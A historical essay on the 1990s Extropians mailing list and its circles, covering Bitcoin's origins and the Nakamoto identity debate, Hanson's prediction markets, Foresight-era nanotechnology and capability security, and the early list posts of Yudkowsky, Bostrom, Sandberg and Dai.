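Bitcoin works without a bank. Users broadcast their payments, and computers across the network compete to solve a Hashcash-style puzzle. The winner adds the latest batch of payments to a shared public record and receives new coins. The puzzles get harder as computers get faster, so each batch still takes ten minutes on average. To rewrite the record, a cheater would need more computing power than all the honest participants combined.

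Nakamoto's paper cites Hashcash and Dai's b-money (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026, *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery*). It does not cite Szabo's bit gold, though in 2010 Nakamoto described Bitcoin as an implementation of both b-money and bit gold.

It is unclear how much Nakamoto learned from either man, since citing an idea doesn't show that Nakamoto built on it. In August 2008 Nakamoto wrote to Back to check the Hashcash citation. The emails that Back later produced in court suggest that Nakamoto did not yet know about b-money and added a citation to it after Back recommended Dai's website. Nakamoto wrote to Dai on August 22, and seems to have first heard of bit gold from him. On this evidence, Nakamoto had largely designed Bitcoin before reading about b-money and bit gold, the two proposals most similar to it. Carreyrou doubts this, because Back's Hashcash paper discusses b-money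 and Nakamoto was about to cite that paper. Back accepts that this is inconsistent.

In a 2011 blog post that Bitcoin Institute's *Nick Szabo* quotes, Szabo credited Nakamoto with fixing "a significant security shortcoming" in bit gold. Bit gold was vulnerable to anyone who could control a majority of the computers keeping its register. Bitcoin requires its computers to do a large amount of computation, which makes a false majority much harder to assemble.

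Finney was among the first to take Bitcoin seriously. He praised Nakamoto's paper and volunteered to receive coins from Nakamoto in the first Bitcoin transaction. When he complimented the code in December 2010, Nakamoto replied, "That means a lot coming from you, Hal." By then Finney had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body. He died on August 28, 2014, and Alcor, the cryonics organization, preserved his body. Max More, then Alcor's chief executive, announced this to the list and wrote that he looked forward to throwing a party "in honor of your revival."

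Finney and Dai also turned to artificial intelligence and decision theory in the years after the list's peak, and joined a different circle through that work.

### Who was Satoshi Nakamoto?

Nobody has established who Nakamoto was. People have suspected Finney, Szabo and Dai, but all three denied being Nakamoto, according to Prisco's account in Turing Church. Prisco suspected that Nakamoto might have read the Extropians list or posted there under another name, but offered no evidence.

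There are specific arguments against two of the three being Nakamoto. A photograph shows Finney running a ten-mile race in April 2009 while Nakamoto was sending emails and bitcoins to someone else. Finney was also dead by August 2015, when a message from one of Nakamoto's accounts appeared in a dispute among Bitcoin's developers. Many people doubted the message because hackers had taken over another of Nakamoto's accounts, but nobody has shown that the message was forged. Dai thinks Nakamoto is unlikely to be Szabo, who invented bit gold, because Nakamoto had to learn about bit gold from Dai. However, Nakamoto might have been pretending not to know about it.

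Benjamin Wallace's 2025 book *The Mysterious Mr. Nakamoto* did not identify Nakamoto. Carreyrou and Freedman proposed Back in their April 2026 *New York Times* article. They showed that Back had suggested most of Bitcoin's main features on the cypherpunks list between 1997 and 1999, and that he said nothing publicly about Bitcoin until shortly after Nakamoto disappeared. They also compared Nakamoto's writing with that of 620 people who had discussed digital money on the cypherpunks, Cryptography and Hashcash lists. Back shared 67 of Nakamoto's 325 hyphenation errors, and the next closest person shared 38. Back denied being Nakamoto more than half a dozen times in one interview and put the similarities down to coincidence.

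The writing evidence is weaker than those numbers make it seem. Carreyrou already suspected Back when he began looking for shared writing habits. He had earlier asked Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist, to run a more standard comparison of twelve suspects. Back came first with Finney almost level, but other candidates overtook Back when Cafiero changed the method. Cafiero called both results inconclusive. Carreyrou and Freedman also left the Extropians list out of their search, so they could not have found a candidate who had discussed digital money only there. Nothing in their article places Back on the list.

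Other writers did not endorse the article's conclusion. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, found the article convincing but noted that it was "written to be convincing," and declined to take a view. Fortune (2026) thought confirmation bias had led the reporter astray. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) still treated the question as open in December 2026, in *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026). It noted that studies of Nakamoto's style had pointed to different people, and that one had ranked Craig Wright highly. A British court found in 2024 that Wright, an Australian, had forged documents to support his claim to be Nakamoto.

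The best proof that someone is Nakamoto would be a message signed with one of Nakamoto's original secret keys, or a transfer of some of the roughly 1.1 million bitcoins that Nakamoto is thought to hold. Huxiu explains that the public keys for many of the early coins are visible to anyone, and that a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys from them. A valid signature would then no longer show that its author was Nakamoto.

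## 1991 to 1998: economists, nanotechnologists and roboticists

The cryptographers wanted money that needed no bank, while Robin Hanson wanted people to use markets to decide what to believe. When McClellan visited the Extropians in 1995, he ranked Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers, though Hanson was still a graduate student. Hanson's main idea was older than the Extropians list, as was much of what the nanotechnologists around Eric Drexler brought to it. They had developed these ideas in the 1980s in a neighboring Californian circle around the Foresight Institute and a software project called Xanadu.

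### From AI research to economics

Hanson left the University of Chicago in 1984 with master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a 1995 history of his project, he wanted to join a community of "idealistic techies" who expected a future full of nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. His CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists five years of machine-learning research at Lockheed, then four years at NASA working on statistical methods for revising probabilities in light of new evidence.

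He was most attracted to Xanadu, a plan to publish linked documents so that readers could easily find every criticism of anything they read. In 1988, just as the project was getting its first serious funding, he began to doubt the plan. He looked for another way to improve how society settles arguments, and thought of betting markets on questions in science and technology.

Hanson spent four years of spare time on the idea but persuaded no one in power. Gambling laws ruled out a real market, and a board game based on it failed to sell. In 1993 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for a doctorate in social science, hoping to be taken seriously as an expert. He worked there as a research assistant to John Ledyard and David Porter, who designed and tested institutions for federal agencies. His CV dates the doctorate to 1998, while George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson*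 gives 1997. After two years in health policy at Berkeley, he joined George Mason's economics faculty in 1999. In May 2000 he was still posting to the Extropians list and signing as a professor.

### How idea futures work

Hanson first presented his proposal to specialists in gambling. He listed himself as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute on *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). The version most Extropians read, *Idea Futures*, came out in issue 8 of *Extropy* in the winter of 1992. Hanson argued in it that experts gain more from being popular and sounding confident than from turning out to be right, and he wanted to reward them for being right.

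His example was a coupon that pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. A bank sells two coupons together for $1, one that pays $1 if the landing happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank risks nothing. People then trade the coupons. If the "yes" coupon sells for 23 cents, the price implies about a 23 percent chance of a landing.

Anyone who disagrees has a reason to trade. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects the "yes" coupon to pay 40 cents on average, so they expect to gain 17 cents by buying it at 23. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent would rather buy the "no" coupon, which costs about 77 cents and which they expect to pay 90 on average. Purchases of "yes" push the "yes" price up, and purchases of "no" push it down. Nobody reached Mars by 2020, so the "yes" coupon would have paid nothing, but that alone would not prove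 23 percent wrong. Prices of 23 cents are accurate if, among many claims at that price, about 23 in a hundred come true.

Hanson had answers to several practical objections:

- Bettors might not want to tie up money for decades, so the coupons could pay in shares or interest-bearing bonds.
- A claim might attract few traders, so a sponsor could pay for a computer program that always offers to buy and sell.
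- Judging a claim might cost more than the money at stake. The bank could then gamble the whole pot, for example by giving $1,000 a one-in-ten chance of becoming $10,000. If the gamble failed, the coupons would be worthless. If it succeeded, there would be enough to pay the judges, and the winning coupons would pay more.

He also considered market manipulation, in a story about a physics student whom nobody believes. The student opens a market on his theory, and his university, to avoid embarrassment, secretly bets enough to push the odds down to 2 percent. The extra money attracts speculators, who hire graduate students to check the calculations. The theory is right, and the student makes $700,000 on a stake of $20,000 but still can't get an academic job. Hanson later tested the reasoning behind the story in laboratory experiments, and he wrote a 2009 paper with Ryan Oprea, "A Manipulator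 Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy."

### The Calgary game

Extropian circles made their clearest contribution by turning Hanson's proposal into working software. In 1994 David McFadzean showed the *Extropy* article to a discussion group that met in a University of Calgary bar. He and another member, Ken Kittlitz, were on the Extropians list, and a third, Sean Morgan, read it without posting. Morgan and Mark James built a play-money version for the web, and Hanson emailed them advice and his old code. They announced a test version to the list on September 23. It had about 30 users within a month and more than 600 by the following April, according to Ars Electronica, which gave Hanson its top prize for the web in 1995.

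The Calgary game later became the Foresight Exchange. In the 2003 post *Idea Futures meme spreads*, a blogger recalled it as the work of "those wacky and ever-inventive Extropians." The admiring essay *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) describes the mailing list as a "distributed research environment." The game fits that description well, but Hanson had the idea behind it three years before the list existed.

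### The Pentagon's market

Hanson became involved in US government work through his Caltech connections. In 2000 Michael Foster, who managed quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to fund work on prediction markets. Two small companies won grants. One worked with professors at the University of Iowa. The other, Net Exchange, which Ledyard had founded, brought in Hanson and Porter, who were both at George Mason by then. Its project was the Policy Analysis Market. *Reason* called the concept Hanson's brainchild, but in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* Hanson credits others too, and says that Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, named the project.

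The market was to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Traders would predict each country's military activity, political stability and economic growth, along with American involvement there. They would also predict combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability in neighboring countries.

Combinations are difficult because even eight yes-or-no events can turn out in 256 ways, too many for buyers and sellers to find each other on every one. In an early trial, about a dozen students traded for real money over several days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson called a serious failure. The team then tested an automated trader that quoted a price on any combination. In laboratory sessions, six people set 255 independent prices in five minutes, and this method was more accurate than the alternatives.

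The public never got to use it. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project at a press conference as a market in terrorism. The Pentagon canceled it the next day (Meirowitz and Tucker 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). Senator John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that he and the program's director had "mutually agreed that this thing should be stopped" (*darpa designing terror market*, 2003).

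Hanson says the senators were wrong, because nobody planned to take bets on individual attacks, but his own account makes their mistake easy to understand. The planned questions included the number of Western casualties from terrorism. DARPA had described the wider program to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. A sample screen in the background of the project's website mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Bets would have been limited to a few tens of dollars, and the first traders were to be a hundred testers with $100 each. Nobody in Congress asked the team about any of this before the project was cancelled.

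### From idea futures to Polymarket

Worldwide trading on prediction markets grew from $15.8 billion in 2024 to about $63.5 billion in 2025, according to 1440's *Prediction Markets*. The best-known American platforms are Kalshi and Polymarket. Most of the business comes from sports betting. Morrow reports in *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets* that this is not what the economists had hoped for.

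Much of this would probably exist without Hanson. According to Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline*, Americans bet heavily on presidential elections long before opinion polls, and the favorite almost always won between 1868 and 1940. Three economists at the University of Iowa, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, opened their own election market in 1988, the same year Hanson had his idea. It had fewer than 200 traders and less than $5,000. Hanson acknowledges on his web page about idea futures that others had published similar proposals. On his home page he claims only to have been the first to write in detail about creating and subsidizing such markets for a wide range of important questions.

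His most useful technical contribution is probably the automated trader, in a form he called the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a yes-or-no claim, the program sets the price of a "yes" coupon, in dollars, at

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" coupons it has sold, and *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. With *b* at 100, the price starts at 50 cents. A trader who buys 40 "yes" coupons pays about $22 in total and moves the price to about 60 cents. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move. The sponsor can never lose more than *b* times the natural logarithm of 2, or about $69 in this case, so it knows in advance the most it could pay for the information.

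Hanson used such methods again from 2010 to 2015, in forecasting markets for the US intelligence services' research agency. He also proposed "futarchy," a form of government that would use betting markets to choose policies for meeting goals set by voters.

Prediction markets still confuse people in the way his Mars example suggests. In August 2026 Polymarket gave Francesca Hong a 96 percent chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and Kalshi gave almost the same. She lost by nearly 4,000 votes. One of Kalshi's founders pointed out that "5% is not 0%," according to Truthdig's *What Are the Chances*. This is correct, but the same could be said after any single failure, so the accuracy of the prices can only be judged over many elections.

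### The Foresight Institute and the Extropians

Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, popularized nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers," tiny machines that would build things by positioning molecules. He also warned that such machines, and advanced AI, could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. In 1986, he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for these technologies. *Biography*, a 1997 note on Peterson's career, lists her as the institute's executive director.

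Foresight called its supporters Senior Associates. Vetter (1994) reported in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* that more than 70 of them came to a meeting in October 1994 to hear Drexler and other researchers. Many of these people also knew the Extropians. In June 1999 Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice president, told the list that Foresight had "a close and synergistic relationship with ExI." He urged subscribers to join Foresight and volunteer at its office. He also wrote that many early members of the list were still close to the institute but had become too busy to follow the discussion.

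Reboil's contents pages for the magazine and Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* make it possible to be more exact about who did what.

| Person | Posts to the list | In *Extropy* | At Extropy Institute events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Yes, including 1998 and 2000 | Four articles and a forum, issues 8 to 14 | Panel on AI, 1997 |
| Eric Drexler | None known | Parts of two group features, issues 12 and 15 | Keynote, 1997 |
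| Christine Peterson | None known | None listed | Talk, 1997; panel, 1999 |
| Ralph Merkle | None known | Two articles, issues 11 and 17 | Talk, 1994; panel on AI, 1997 |
| Mark Miller | None known | Two-part interview, joint article and forecasts, issues 10 to 15 | Talks, 1997 and 2001 |
| J. Storrs Hall | None known | Six pieces, issues 9 to 14 | None listed |
| Hans Moravec | None known | Two articles, issues 9 and 10 | Keynote, 1994 |
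| Marvin Minsky | None known | None listed | Keynote, 1995; panel on AI, 1997 |

Everyone in the table was an associate of the institute, but only Hanson certainly posted to the list, though the others may have too. Most of the articles date from before July 1996, when the list had no public archive, but a full search of the later messages might turn up a few names. For now, the claim that Drexler was on the list rests on the 1994 *Wired* article that Wikipedia cites.

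### Miller and programs that trade

Mark Miller, a software designer at Xanadu, did his best-known early work with Drexler. In three papers published in 1988, they proposed *agoric computing*, which they named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Normally an operating system decides which program uses the processor and how much memory each program gets. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to buy processor time and memory from one another.

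In their scheme, programs bid for processor time in an auction. Keeping data in memory costs rent, and the system removes any data that nobody will pay for. Programs earn money by charging others for their services. Prices direct the machine's resources to the programs that can make best use of them, without a central planner. Extropians admired this kind of "spontaneous order" in human economies.

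A market of this kind works only if programs can't steal, so Miller spent much of his career on *capability security*. On an ordinary computer, a game or text editor can often read every file its user can. Under capability security, a program starts with no access to anything outside itself. It can open a file only if somebody gives it a "capability," an unforgeable reference that grants permission to use that file. A malicious program can then damage only what people have given it access to.

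Miller and several colleagues built these rules into a programming language called E. In *The SkyNet Virus* (2004), a discussion on the programming site Lambda the Ultimate, one contributor wrote that E made this type of security "vastly easier" than any other existing language did, and that the community working on it was quite small. Miller completed a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University in 2006 and then joined Google, where he worked on making JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, more secure.

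Miller brought these interests to the Extropians. His talk at their 1997 conference was titled "Computer Security as the Future of Law," and he and Nick Szabo both spoke at the fifth conference in 2001. Szabo's smart contracts and Miller's capabilities deal with a similar problem, which is how parties who don't trust each other can cooperate through software. But agoric computing came three years before the list, so it cannot have started there.

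### Drexler, Merkle and Hall

Ralph Merkle was both a nanotechnologist and a cryptographer. As a student in the 1970s he helped invent public-key cryptography, on which digital cash depends. By the 1990s he was studying nanotechnology at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. At the first Extropian conference he combined his interests in a talk on "Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation." He argued that future technology might make it possible to work out a frozen brain's original structure from its damaged one, much as a codebreaker recovers a text from a coded message.

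Merkle has stayed involved in cryonics. He and his wife joined Alcor in 1989, and he became a director in 1998, according to his home page, *Ralph C. Merkle*, which also mentions extropians among his interests. Other people sometimes posted his words to the list. In January 2001 a subscriber posted an extract from his commentary on the hazards of nanotechnology (Butler 2001, *Repost from Foresight re nt hazards*). Merkle objected to people who reassured the public by saying that self-replicating machines were impossible. He thought their arguments were bad science and would do more harm than good.

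Drexler was having the same dispute with Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist. Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms, since they would be made of atoms themselves. In April 2003 Drexler replied in an open letter that his designs, like the enzymes in living cells, neither had nor needed such fingers. McCullagh (2003) passed the letter on to his own mailing list in *Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings*.

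By then governments and companies were spending billions on other work they called "nanotechnology," a word they had come to use for almost anything involving very small structures. Merkle, who had become a professor at Georgia Tech, complained in *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology* that it now covered stain-resistant pants and suntan lotion. He kept to the original program. He wrote a book on self-replicating machines with Robert Freitas in 2004, and a series of papers on building diamond by placing carbon atoms with molecular tools. Drexler returned to the subject in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. By then he was working at Oxford, where several former Extropians had also gone.

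J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, wrote more for *Extropy* than any of the others. His best-known idea was "utility fog," a cloud of microscopic robots that could link arms to form a chair or a wall and then let go. He later turned to AI and in 2007 published *Beyond AI*, a book about giving machines a conscience. He was briefly president of the Foresight Institute around 2009. Peterson, who had also been its president, went on to advise MIRI, the AI research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, according to the Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson*.

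### Moravec and Minsky

Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky were established AI researchers before the Extropians existed. Moravec ran a mobile-robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected intelligent machines to succeed humanity. More reviewed the book in the magazine's second issue, and Moravec later contributed "Time Travel and Computing" and "Pigs in Cyberspace." He also gave the keynote, "The Age of Robots," at the first conference in 1994. In a paper from that May, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that robots would reach the level of reptiles within the decade and learn like mammals within the next half century.

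Minsky had looser ties to the Extropians. In October 1994 he wrote in *Scientific American* that people would eventually replace their brains using nanotechnology (Minsky 1994, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*). He already knew the subject from supervising Drexler's doctorate at MIT. His keynote at the Extropians' second conference was about Freud as an AI theorist, and two years later he joined Hanson and Merkle on a panel about whether advanced AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity. Ray Kurzweil became an associate only in June 2001, when he gave the keynote at the fifth conference.

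Subscribers mostly read these men's words secondhand. In April 1997 one subscriber forwarded a message in which Moravec said he was "working like crazy" on his next book (Leitl 1997, *FYI*). The best-documented direct exchange took place in a journal. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster computers, and used past trends to estimate when machines would be powerful enough to match a person.

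Hanson objected that researchers in many of the fields concerned blamed their slow progress on how much knowledge they still had to put into their machines. If they were right, progress would not depend on computer speed alone. Moravec replied on March 18, 1998, conceding that the paper was really a popular book chapter and that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them."

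## 1996 to 2002: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and the other new posters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg first appeared on the Extropians list in the four months after it opened to the public in July 1996. Wei Dai joined the following year. All four later became known for their writing on superintelligence or related problems, but in 1996 Bostrom and Sandberg were students and Yudkowsky was 17.

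David McFadzean, who had shown Hanson's article on betting markets to his discussion group in Calgary, managed the list's new server. Max More introduced him as the Extropy Institute's new list administrator on July 25, 1996. According to *The Future Is Extropian*, McFadzean was a director of the institute from 2001 to 2004. From 2001 to 2003 he also worked at the AI company a2i2 with Peter Voss, its founder, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

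Some of the original subscribers moved to the new server too. Finney (1996) told the list in August that he had joined in August 1991 and had spent the day reading very old posts, some of which he was thinking of reposting. So he, like More, had his own copy of at least part of the private list. He noticed that More's principles had changed since 1991, when they included neither Intelligent Technology nor Spontaneous Order.

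The table lists the earliest known post by each of the four. Dai said he was new when he wrote his, but the other three could have posted to the private list before July 1996.

| Person | Earliest known post | Age | Occupation | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | July 29, 1996 | 24 | Student in Stockholm | Intelligence and how to enhance it |
| Nick Bostrom | August 13, 1996 | 23 | Student in London | Humanity's long-term prospects |
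| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 18, 1996 | 17 | None, self-taught | Reaching the singularity |
| Wei Dai | September 20, 1997 | Not public | Cryptographer | Probability and personal identity |

### Extinction and the values of machines

Sandberg's first known post was about the word "extropy." Max More had defined it as a measure of intelligence, information and several other good things, and another subscriber had asked what its units were. Sandberg (1996) thought it was too early to quantify extropy. He also disliked talking about intelligence as if it were "some golden liquid in our brains," and preferred to call it an ability.

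Bostrom, who then signed himself Niklas, started with what Hanson called the Great Filter, the subject of an essay Hanson revised for years. Hanson (1998) reasoned in *The Great Filter* that because space near Earth looks lifeless, any given piece of dead matter has an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that spreads through the universe, so at least one step on the way must be extremely hard. Humanity may have a long future if the hard step is already behind us, for example the origin of life, but probably does not if it lies ahead.

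A few days before Bostrom wrote, NASA scientists announced possible traces of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars. By Hanson's argument this was bad news, because if life had begun separately on two neighboring planets, its origin was very unlikely to be the difficult step.

Bostrom (1996) urged every transhumanist to read the essay and looked for ways to avoid its conclusion. He suggested that the hard step might come between simple life and high intelligence, that advanced beings might stay at home, content with virtual reality or drugs, or that they might spread in ways humans cannot see. He also considered the possibility that intelligent life almost always destroys itself, and wrote that it would be "interesting to list the ways in which this could happen." He published such a list in a 2002 paper, where he called these dangers existential risks.

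Hanson answered in less than three hours, and Sandberg the next day. Hanson (1996) replied in *The Great Filter* that even beings who lived in virtual reality would want more and more hardware to run it on, and that one of them would be enough to start an expansion. In September he wrote that if a hard step lay in the future, humanity would have a chance of about one in 10<sup>20</sup> of spreading through space, and Extropians "should become obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios." He recommended *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie for a list of them.

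List members also discussed the motives of superintelligent machines that summer. On August 26 More wrote that superintelligences in computer networks could have enormous power to extort things from people, and that researchers should therefore consider what values to build into them. Sandberg agreed the next morning, but warned that values "might be hard to code." He liked an idea from David Brin's science fiction, in which people raise AIs rather like children so that they pick up human values.

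More wrote little about such dangers in his principles, but he plainly saw one here. He and Sandberg proposed no method in their brief exchange, but they identified a problem that AI alignment researchers still work on.

Bostrom was already uneasy about the list's standards. On August 19 he posted *Dilettantism*, a mock argument between two versions of himself. One Niklas complained that people without even a first degree in a subject were making very strong claims about it. The other replied that this was a mailing list and not an academic journal, that its mix of people was part of the attraction, and that the first Niklas didn't read most of the messages anyway. By October 1997 Bostrom was in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics and had built a website for academic transhumanists. He told the list in *Foundations of Transhumanism* that the site's emphasis was on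 quality and that he had filled some gaps with short papers of his own, an approach he followed for most of his later career.

### Yudkowsky's plan for the end of history

Yudkowsky's first known message advertised two web pages that he considered "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth." The first, "Staring Into The Singularity," argued that nobody could understand beings smarter than humans, so discussing life after the singularity was futile. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) summed up its practical advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

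The other page was about "Algernon's Law," which he named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. It holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be an evolutionary disadvantage, because if a small change made people smarter without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. He offered a practical guide to making such a trade-off deliberately.

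Later that month Yudkowsky drafted an outline for introducing the singularity to newcomers. It began with a definition, then covered nanotechnology, the danger of runaway self-replicating machines ("gray goo"), and people who would use their increased intelligence to increase it further. The last point was "Summary: History is about to end." In *Extropian Form Letter*, he asked the list what he had left out and which objections he had to answer. The outline included pessimists, as the "Doomsday faction," but Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to arrive soon.

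In 1996, Bostrom, Hanson, More and Sandberg discussed extinction and the values of superintelligent machines on the list before Yudkowsky, then a teenager, made his first known post. He was less worried than they were at the time. Jon Evans therefore oversimplifies in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* when he traces today's effective altruism and AI risk movements, among other things, to Yudkowsky's arrival. Yudkowsky later did more than anyone else from the list to organize people around AI risk, beginning with the institute he co-founded in 2000.

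Yudkowsky became one of the list's best-known characters. *Extropians By Subject*, an index to the August 2000 messages, lists threads called "Eliezer's Name," "Eli is thinking about getting a new name" and "Eliezer in the mass media," and someone forwarded anagrams of his full name. Most of the month's other threads had nothing to do with AI. Subscribers discussed genetically modified rice, gun laws, a sunken Russian submarine, the safety of tofu and whether Stephen King could sell a novel online by installments. One thread was called "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs," Hanson's slogan for futarchy.

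### Dai's question about copies

Dai introduced himself in September 1997 with a question, and apologized in case it was inappropriate. He described a volunteer who goes to sleep while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact copy of the volunteer and wakes both in identical rooms. If it lands tails, the volunteer wakes alone. Dai asked what probability someone waking up should give to being the copy, and to the coin having landed heads. He also asked what the original should think about the coin after learning that they are the original.

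He saw two reasonable sets of answers.

- One starts from the coin. Heads has a probability of 1/2, and a person waking after heads is equally likely to be the original or the copy, so the chance of being the copy is 1/4. Learning that one is not the copy removes that quarter. Of the remaining 3/4, heads accounts for 1/4 and tails for 1/2, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3.
- The other treats the three people who might wake up as equally likely: the original after heads, the copy after heads, and the original after tails. The chance of being the copy is then 1/3 and the chance of heads is 2/3. After learning that one is the original, the chance of heads is 1/2.

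Finney (1997) welcomed Dai to the list and tried to settle the matter by counting. He imagined repeating the experiment on everyone it produced, drew a chart of six tosses that ended with eight people, and worked out how often each of them had just been copied. The averages were 1/4 for being a new copy and 1/2 for heads, as in Dai's first set. For the third question he got 49/160 (about 31 percent), which is close to 1/3. It took him about four tries. Yudkowsky reached Dai's first set by a shorter method that afternoon.

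Two days later Bostrom pointed out that the question was closely related to the Doomsday argument, on which he had written a paper. According to that argument, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. Someone picked at random is unlikely to be among the very first, so humanity probably has fewer people still to come than most of us would expect. One difficulty is deciding who belongs in the sample. Dai replied that his own puzzle avoided this, because the only people to consider were one's possible copies. On September 27 Bostrom added that a copy making bets need not care as much about money that goes to the other copies as about its own.

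All four men kept working on questions about reasoning under uncertainty, and for Bostrom and Dai the connection to later work is direct. Bostrom published a book on the subject, *Anthropic Bias*, in 2002. That June, Dai started a thread on the list, "self-sampling assumption is incorrect," disputing one of Bostrom's central principles. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records that Dai set out a new decision theory on the website LessWrong in August 2009 and applied it to this type of problem three weeks later.

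He developed these ideas on the Extropians list and elsewhere. According to the same timeline, he started 22 threads on the list between 1997 and 2003, half of them in his first six months. From January 1998 he asked many of his questions about probability on his own mailing list, which he announced to the Extropians.

Hanson and Finney met again in the September 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity. By then these people had been reading one another's arguments for at least a year. Some were in Britain, Sweden and California and would have had few other chances to meet.

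Bostrom is harder to find in the archive than the others because his signature changed. He signed as Niklas in August 1996, Nicholas in September 1997 and Nick by that October.

### Posters who went elsewhere

Many active posters did not go into AI. Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer, was on the list by April 1999. A reply to one of his messages shows that he was still there in December 2001, when he asked for a geographic survey of the institute's members. In 2002 he rewrote the software that runs Wikipedia.

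In April 2000 Mike Linksvayer sent the list a long account of a Stanford symposium where Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle and others discussed whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, told the audience that people should give up some dangerous technologies, and by Linksvayer's account he put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Linksvayer later worked at Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes free licenses for sharing creative work, and was representing it at a festival in Austin by March 2004.

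Linksvayer (2000), in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity By 2100?*, found Joy's approach alarmist and authoritarian but thought many of his concerns were valid. He added that nothing he had heard from the other panelists or read on the list suggested that extinction "isn't a real possibility." This is useful evidence about the list in 2000 because it comes from an ordinary participant with no theory of extinction to promote. He also doubted Merkle's proposal to keep tiny machines from copying themselves out of control by having them take instructions from outside instead of carrying their own. He objected that machines able to receive good instructions could also receive bad ones.

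Alexander Chislenko, known as Sasha, helped organize the institute's third conference. In September 1996 he asked the cypherpunks, in *CONF/ORG* (Chislenko, 1996), which summer weekends would not clash with other "extropian/transhumanist/libertarian/life-extension/cypherpunk" events. He evidently expected the same people to attend all of them. He died in 2000.

Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist, published *The Spike*, one of the first popular books about the singularity, in 1997. His name is among the answers to a personality quiz that went round the list in April 1999, along with Sandberg's, Burch's and Crocker's. Mitchell Porter, another Australian, once sent a private email to everyone by mistake. "By way of penance," Porter (1997), in *whoops (re*, reported that the Japanese company NEC had developed a memory chip that could hold the complete works of Shakespeare 64 times over.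 By mid-1999 he was one of the people other subscribers missed.

### "Nextropians: Where R They Now?"

In June 1999 a subscriber using the name Heywood Floyd, a character in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, asked what had become of the list's earlier participants. He called them "Nextropians" and wondered whether they were writing to one another in private while everyone else made fools of themselves in public. Somebody looked up the missing people and posted web pages for most of them, but Floyd replied that a website was no substitute for taking part.

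Some of the missing posters had clear reasons for their absence. Keith Henson was in a legal fight with the Church of Scientology. Russell Whitaker was working 90-hour weeks in Silicon Valley, and another subscriber had said he was doing extropy instead of talking about it. One person thought to be missing was still posting.

Floyd also names Merkle, Moravec and Vinge, but that is poor evidence that any of them posted to the list. He admitted that he had never seen Vinge in an online discussion, and suggested that Vinge either hated mailing lists or wrote only in private. Floyd seems to have mixed people he remembered from the list with others he associated with the movement, as later writers have often done.

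Three of the institute's officers and founders answered him. Max More called the idea of a private conspiracy silly and recommended a course in logic, which he was teaching. He wrote that some former posters were busy and others had probably got what they wanted from the list. He thought a few of the current ones "would probably have better lives" if they posted less.

Bell, signing as T.O. Morrow, doubted that there had ever been a golden age. Bell (1999) recalled that in the early 1990s the list had "a bad infection of argumentative and poorly-informed subscribers." The institute set up a process for governing the list and expelled at least one person, who apparently came back under a series of pseudonyms. Bell also denied that the early participants had been better known. Many were not well known at the time, and many others never became famous, so nobody mentioned them when comparing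 the old list with the new one.

His point also applies to later accounts of the list. Even twenty famous people would be only about one percent of the authors in the public archive.

Greg Burch, the institute's vice president and a lawyer in Texas, gave the most hopeful answer. He compared the list to an incubator and rejected the idea that it was a "seed pod" that had done its job. Burch (1999) wrote that the projects early members had talked about were now more than full-time jobs, and that one person as closely associated with transhumanism as More was too busy to open his own email. New ideas from the list still reached such people, he wrote, and newcomers judged the movement by what they read there. He also advised readers to meet in person, since "a lot of real work got done at the hotel bar" during the last Foresight conference.

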